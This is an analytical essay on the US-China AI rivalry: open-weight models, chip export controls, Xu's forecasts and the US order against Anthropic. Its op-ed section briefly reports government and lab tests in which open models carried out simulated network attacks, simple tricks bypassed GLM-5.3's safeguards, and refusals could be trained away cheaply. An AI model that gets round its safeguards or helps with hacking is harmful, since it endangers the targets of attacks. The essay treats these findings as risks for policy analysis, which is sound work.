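### The op-ed with Nathan Lambert

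In June 2026, days after the White House restricted access to Anthropic's best models, Xu and Lambert published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* on their own sites. Several media outlets had turned it down. The two feared that new AI rules would restrict or ban open models, on purpose or by accident. They begin by saying that more than 90% of ordinary software relies on open source, and claim that the same argument applies to AI.

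They point out that generations of students learned to program by reading and changing free code. Open-weight models offer part of this. Students can inspect and retrain them, which no closed model allows, but usually can't see the training data.

They argue that free tools help innovation because people can try ideas without a large bill or the threat of a lawsuit. The first version of Facebook ran on open source software, and start-ups in coding and law now use open models. Harvey, for example, later built its legal model on Kimi K3.

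They also argue that open models protect competition, as Linux did by weakening Microsoft's hold on computing and Android did by keeping Apple from controlling the smartphone market. In their view, Anthropic and OpenAI are now a duopoly, and open models are the only counterweight. That is an exaggeration, since Google also sells leading closed models, and Xu's own July letter describes Google, Meta and SpaceXAI as "nibbling at their heels". But free models do put pressure on prices.

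Xu and Lambert's strongest argument is about China. They argue that if Washington limits open models because Chinese labs make the best ones, American start-ups will lose cheap tools and the rest of the world will use the Chinese models anyway. They want more support for American open models instead.

The security argument is much weaker. Xu and Lambert say that an open model sends no data to its developer when a company runs it on its own machines. This is true, and it protects the company using the model, but it doesn't protect people from attackers who might use the model against them.

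They also cite the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This works for source code because a programmer can read it, find the faulty line and publish a correction. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading them. Researchers have to test the model, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Access to the weights helps researchers study and retrain the model, and Albergotti notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of a hidden backdoor in a Chinese one. But that lack of evidence is less reassuring for weights than it would be for code that thousands of people have read.

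Corrections also work differently for open models than for open-source software. When developers fix a flaw in Linux, people install the new version and are safer. But if a model turns out to be good at breaking into banks, criminals can keep using the old copy. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that developers who have released a model's weights can no longer withdraw it, monitor its use or ban users. Users can also train away its refusals, which the House committees say costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

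How much this matters depends on what the model can do, and open models improved quickly after the op-ed appeared. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and found that it was as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Anthropic model.

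Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had already tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

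Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more worrying. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a model with similar abilities from general release.

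At least one serious attack has already involved an open source tool. The House committees cite public reports that the hackers who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the case doesn't prove that the attack depended on published weights.

Xu and Lambert acknowledge such dangers in only one sentence, where they call the security implications of open models near the frontier "worth monitoring". They don't say what result would change their minds, and they don't mention biological weapons or losing control of an AI system. Three months later, the situation they considered worth monitoring had arrived, at least in hacking.

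Their best reply is that a ban would come too late, because an American law can't delete model files already on computers around the world. Criminals would ignore the ban, while law-abiding companies would lose a cheap way to look for security holes in their own systems, a use that Fasano and colleagues also recognise.

Critics can answer that the time to act is before a release, because nobody can undo one. Z.ai itself held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A longer delay would give defenders more time to fix the flaws such a model can find. But Washington can order only American labs to wait, so critics still need a way to influence Chinese ones. The op-ed makes a good case against banning Americans from using open models, but it gives little reason to think every model is safe to release.

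### What Washington did

The Trump administration responded to K3 by defending open-weight AI while accusing Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Axios expected a listing to cut off American access to a lab's models, but that isn't certain, because Z.ai was on the list when GLM-5.3 came out and still released the weights to everyone.

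In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese labs of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Alibaba is among them, which fits poorly with Xu's theory that labs with rich parent companies have less need to copy. The same month, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

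The House chairs' report of 20 November is the most detailed attack so far on American use of Chinese models. The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the chairs' 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Private companies such as Airbnb could presumably keep using them for other work.

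The chairs also want an American open-weight initiative, which Xu and Lambert had proposed in June. Both groups say the United States has no open model that can compete on price and performance. By late November, the debate had moved towards limits on Chinese models in sensitive places, and the general ban that worried Xu was not among the main proposals. His warning that restrictions would drive other countries to Chinese models remains untested.

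### iOS and Android by 2029

In his investor letter of 22 July 2026, published in Interconnected, Xu predicted that within three years the AI model market would look like the smartphone market. Anthropic and OpenAI would resemble Apple, with the highest profits and customers who are locked in but mostly content. Google and ByteDance might join them. A large number of open models, many of them Chinese, would be like Android phones, each earning less but together bringing AI to far more businesses and devices. Xu thinks this outcome is likely and desirable. He concedes the comparison is imperfect, since the AI market is bigger and has room for more winners.

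Xu had made the Android comparison before, writing in 2021 that Baidu's open source driving software, Apollo, might become the Android of self-driving cars. In his 2026 history, he credits Apollo with 20 million robotaxi rides, but all of them were in Baidu's own service, whereas Android succeeded because competing manufacturers built their phones on it.

Google also pays for most of Android's development and earns the money back through advertising and its app store. Open models have no common sponsor, so each lab must pay to train its own, and DeepSeek was still losing money in 2026. If several leading Chinese labs stop releasing their best weights before July 2029, Xu's forecast will probably be wrong. Alibaba's reorganisation and Moonshot's stricter licence are early signs of pressure to stop, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access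 to the most advanced models.

The comparison with Apple could also fail. An iPhone owner who switches to Android has to replace the phone and many of the apps, whereas Lambert has said that getting access to a new closed model is almost effortless. If business customers switch models whenever prices change, or if open models become good enough for nearly all paid work, Anthropic and OpenAI will struggle to earn margins like Apple's. Xu gives no figures for profits or market share, and his claim that the open developers "will do fine" could be true in almost any outcome short of a collapse.

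## What he says about chip controls and the US-China AI race

Xu's forecast of plentiful Chinese open models depends on Chinese labs getting enough chips to train them, which American export controls are meant to prevent. He thinks the controls work, at least in the short term. He told ChinaTalk that they had "worked reasonably well", and that Chinese labs would have gone much further without them. Many commentators disagreed when DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025, taking it as proof that the controls had failed.

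He also said people were confusing a tactic with a strategy. Export controls were one tactic for carrying out "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's strategy of guarding a few important technologies very strictly. A tactic can succeed even if the strategy is a bad idea. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* also treats controls as a tool rather than a strategy, and adds that they may cost American companies sales that would have funded research.

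Xu objects mostly to how Washington designs and extends chip controls, not to the controls themselves. In June 2025 he called the limits on chipmaking machines one of the most effective ways of slowing China's chip industry, though he left open whether the rivalry behind them was worthwhile. In *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, he welcomed a proposal to make advanced chips report their location. Nvidia denied that smuggling was a serious problem, while people who claimed to know its scale wouldn't show their evidence, and location data could settle some of the argument. He also noticed a gap in the plan, which is that a Chinese company can legally rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre, and a location check wouldn't flag this.

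Congress has since taken up the idea. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify where their AI chips are. Xu was warier of another proposal in the White House plan, which would restrict the parts Chinese companies need to build their own chipmaking machines. He called it an escalation that went against the friendlier trade talks of the time, but he didn't argue that the restriction would fail.

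### Huawei after the blacklisting

Xu's main example of what controls provoke is Huawei, in his history of Chinese open source for Interconnected. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company on 15 May 2019. Huawei lost access to chips from Intel and Qualcomm and to Google's Android services. Losing the Android services badly hurt its phone business. Washington later stopped TSMC from making the chips that Huawei designed itself.

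Huawei had been preparing since 2012, when it started several "Plan B" projects to replace Western technology. It began work on its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2015 and on a kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, in 2016. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, saw a working version of HarmonyOS in 2017. After the blacklisting, Huawei put its full resources into these unfinished projects and published much of the code:

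- openEuler, an operating system for servers, on the last day of 2019
- openGauss, a database, and MindSpore, software for building AI models, during 2020
- OpenHarmony, a version of its operating system for phones and other devices, in September 2020

In October 2024 Huawei launched HarmonyOS NEXT, which contains no Android code and uses the company's own kernel instead of Linux. Xu concludes that sanctions made open source necessary for Huawei's survival. An operating system is of little use unless outside developers write software for it, and publishing the code was a way to attract them.

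Huawei began its replacements seven years before the blacklisting, so the sanctions sped up work already under way. Even with that head start, Huawei needed more than five years to get rid of Android completely. A supporter of controls could cite the same history as evidence that they give the US more time.

Huawei also had help from Linux, which anyone can download. It kept using Linux throughout, and in December 2022 it was the largest contributor to a new version. A chipmaker can't get the same kind of help, because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can't be downloaded.

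### Whether software can make up for scarce chips

Xu's best attempt to extend the argument to chips is *The Real DeepSeek Moment Just Arrived*, an Interconnected post from August 2025. DeepSeek had just released V3.1 and said it had chosen the UE8M0 FP8 number format to suit China's next generation of chips. Shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 20% in a day.

FP8 is an 8-bit number format that saves memory, and DeepSeek had already used it for V3. It covers only a narrow range, so software groups the numbers into blocks and multiplies every number in a block by the same scale factor. UE8M0 uses all eight bits of the scale factor for the exponent, so the factor can only be a power of two. Chips can multiply by a power of two very easily, but the scaling is less precise.

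Xu thought this might let Chinese companies train large models on chips with less memory and slower connections, including those that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could already make. He also thought Chinese chip designers would now build for DeepSeek's models instead of chasing Nvidia's latest product. He admitted that the bet "could fail spectacularly".

A more efficient number format lets each chip do more work but doesn't increase the supply of chips. Xu had previously expected SMIC to need years to meet even Chinese demand, and his new optimism depended on SMIC reaching volume production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support the same format, so the efficiency gains aren't exclusive to China.

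Later evidence supports him on software more than on supply. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek still handled most of its users' requests on Western hardware, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model.

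Chinese lab leaders have been complaining about the shortage for some time. In the ChinaTalk interview, Xu passed on a leak from a January 2025 meeting where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Premier Li Qiang that the lab needed more chips and that export controls really hurt. Liang was asking for help, so he had a reason to stress the problem. Xu still found the leak believable, and said that even $100 billion wouldn't let DeepSeek build whatever it liked, partly because of the controls.

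Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI because they make its dependence more painful. This is close to Xu's reading of Huawei. But a country can be desperate for better chips for many years before it can make them.

Washington meanwhile loosened the limit in December 2025, when it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee, according to Babic and Wong's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). The H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as well suited to training large models and cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, the previous legal maximum. If a Chinese lab trains its next big model on H200s, its success will be weak evidence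 that strict controls fail or that Huawei can replace Nvidia.

### The grand bargain

In June 2025, just before trade talks in London, Xu sketched a possible deal in Interconnected's *Contours of a US-China Tech Grand Bargain*. He assumed Donald Trump mainly wanted to reduce America's trade deficit in goods. He divided the technology issues into four groups.

| Issue | Side with the advantage | What Xu expected |
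|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, batteries and manufacturing know-how | China | Technology licensing, more likely than Chinese car factories in America |
| Chipmaking machines | United States | No significant change |
| AI chips | United States | More sales to China unlikely |
| Access to consumers | China | A TikTok deal as part of any bargain |

Xu based his forecast on AI chips on his view that Beijing didn't believe in human-level AI strongly enough to rely on an uncertain supply of weakened Nvidia chips, while Washington believed in it too strongly to want them sold. That left only Nvidia and the big Chinese technology companies keen on the trade. If sales did resume, he wrote, it would be because of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

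He was wrong about Washington, which allowed H20 sales that summer and H200 sales in December. Huang lobbied hard, but SemiAnalysis also cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said Nvidia sales had to resume before China would restart shipments of essential materials. If Lutnick was right, the two governments traded an American advantage for a Chinese one, as they would in the kind of bargain Xu described. Xu was closer to right about Beijing, which by August was reportedly considering a ban on the H20.

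He also did fairly well on the other issues. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes a deal under which ByteDance would sell its majority share of TikTok, though Beijing did not confirm it at first. Members of Congress were still trying to tighten the rules on chipmaking machines in spring 2026.

On 12 August 2025, the day after Trump extended a pause in tariffs by 90 days, Xu put the chance of a grand bargain between the US and China at 55% in *P(Grand Bargain) = 55%* (2025). He compared the expected deal to the season finale of a reality show. At the end of the year, the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo was still arguing for one in Foreign Affairs, in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu, 2025). In May 2026, a working group at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy expected stable relations but no major deal from Trump's coming visit to China, because neither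 side had prepared one (NCAFP, 2026). By July, the US Treasury secretary was threatening Chinese AI labs with sanctions. So far the two governments have made smaller trades and extended truces but haven't reached a full bargain, though one outcome can't refute a 55% forecast.

### From race to co-opetition

In Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition* (November 2025), Xu criticised himself for repeatedly calling US-China AI a race. He now considered the word lazy because it implies a finishing line and a single winner. He proposed "co-opetition" instead, and divided it into three parts.

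The first is competition, which he says is as fierce between labs in the same country as between the two countries. The second is cooperation, for which Xu cites a count by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found US-Chinese teams wrote 12% of the AI papers it examined from 2022 to 2024. For the third, he stretches the word to include "co-opting", or building on the other side's work, often without saying so. The Chinese start-up 01.ai used Meta's Llama models this way, and the American start-up Deep Cogito advertised its model as the best open one by a US company, although it had adapted the model from DeepSeek's V3.

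The word describes companies well but governments less well. Two firms can use each other's published code without trusting each other, and Xu acknowledges that the 12% figure predates DeepSeek's fame. Six weeks later he returned to sporting language in *The AI Competition as a Football Game* (Xu, 2026), which gives a half-time score of USA 29, China 25.

Xu's February 2026 post *Does AI Have a Zero-Sum Problem?* is mostly about the United States. He compares AI to free trade, which brought small benefits to many people and severe losses to a few. He worries about graduates who can't find work and towns that get a data centre but few lasting jobs. He deliberately leaves out the "beat China" argument. But in a November post he had conceded that talk of a race can motivate a population to do big things, and a government facing a public backlash against AI may find that especially useful.

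Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a serious case for a large American lead in early 2025, arguing that China would use human-level AI for military purposes if it developed it first. Anthropic argued again for tighter controls in 2026. The Register's *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, but that doesn't make the military concern unfounded.

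On ChinaTalk, Xu responded to Amodei by distinguishing military systems, over which countries would compete, from business software and medicine, which could benefit everyone. Chip controls can't easily separate these uses, because the same chips can train a model for drug research or for hacking, and often the same model can do both. Xu said he didn't know much about military matters, and found cyberattacks more plausible than AI-designed weapons.

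He is right that AI development has no obvious end point, but a lead of even a few months can give defenders time to prepare. Supporters of controls only need to show that the benefits of such a lead outweigh the drawbacks of the controls.

Other critics of the race want the two governments to cooperate on safety. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. Xu has some sympathy with this view, since he told ChinaTalk that he worried more about terrorists and other rogue actors than about governments. But none of the four parts of his grand bargain concerns AI safety.

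Adding it would be difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that at the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. It opposes any exchange of chips for safety promises. If the two are negotiated together, each side has a reason to hold back on safety until it gets what it wants on chips.

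### How far apart the two countries are

In October 2024 Xu published a paid post titled *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu, 2024), but the gap narrowed by most measures of model performance.

The best-known estimate, from Stanford's AI Index, put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, Futurism reports. It is based on Arena scores, for which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If the leading score was around 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and under the usual rating formula the American model would win roughly 56% of those comparisons. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares this with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. A range that wide probably comes from several tests, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

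Voters mostly judge ordinary answers, but harder tasks can show a larger gap. Kimi K3 got much less far than the best American models in the simulated network attack that British and American government testers ran in July. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis from August that found American models still ahead on benchmarks, but by less than before. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts China a few months behind, down from as much as five years. All these estimates can miss models that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with a strong hacking model in spring 2026.

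The subtitle of Xu's post mentions Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a "cloud war", so computing power may be a fairer test of his forecast. The United States is far ahead in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion to China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford report. Those figures leave out state money, and higher spending doesn't necessarily mean better models.

### The order against Anthropic

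On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said the order came in a letter at 5:21 pm that didn't explain the security concern in detail (quoted in Willison, 2026). To make sure it complied, the company shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would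 start restoring access the next day.

Xu published *The Great American Tech “Crackdown” Is Looking Like China’s* in Interconnected four days before the order ended. He compared Amodei, who had published an essay on AI policy two days before the order, to Jack Ma, who criticised Chinese financial regulation in a 2020 speech. The stock market listing of Ma's company, Ant, was then put on hold indefinitely. Xu also objected that OpenAI now needed the government to approve its customers before it could release a new product.

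The comparison with Ma depends heavily on timing. Xu doesn't say that the essay caused the order, and the two-day gap between them is weak evidence that it did. He had rightly rejected the same kind of reasoning when people read a political message into DeepSeek's release of R1 on Trump's inauguration day.

The scale was also very different, as Xu partly admits by putting "crackdown" in quotation marks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates China's crackdown from 2020 to late 2022, and Xu himself says it wiped out the private education industry and permanently damaged gaming. The American order affected two products for 18 days. His stronger point is about the officials' power. They shut down a company's best products in an evening without giving it a detailed reason, and they could do so again.
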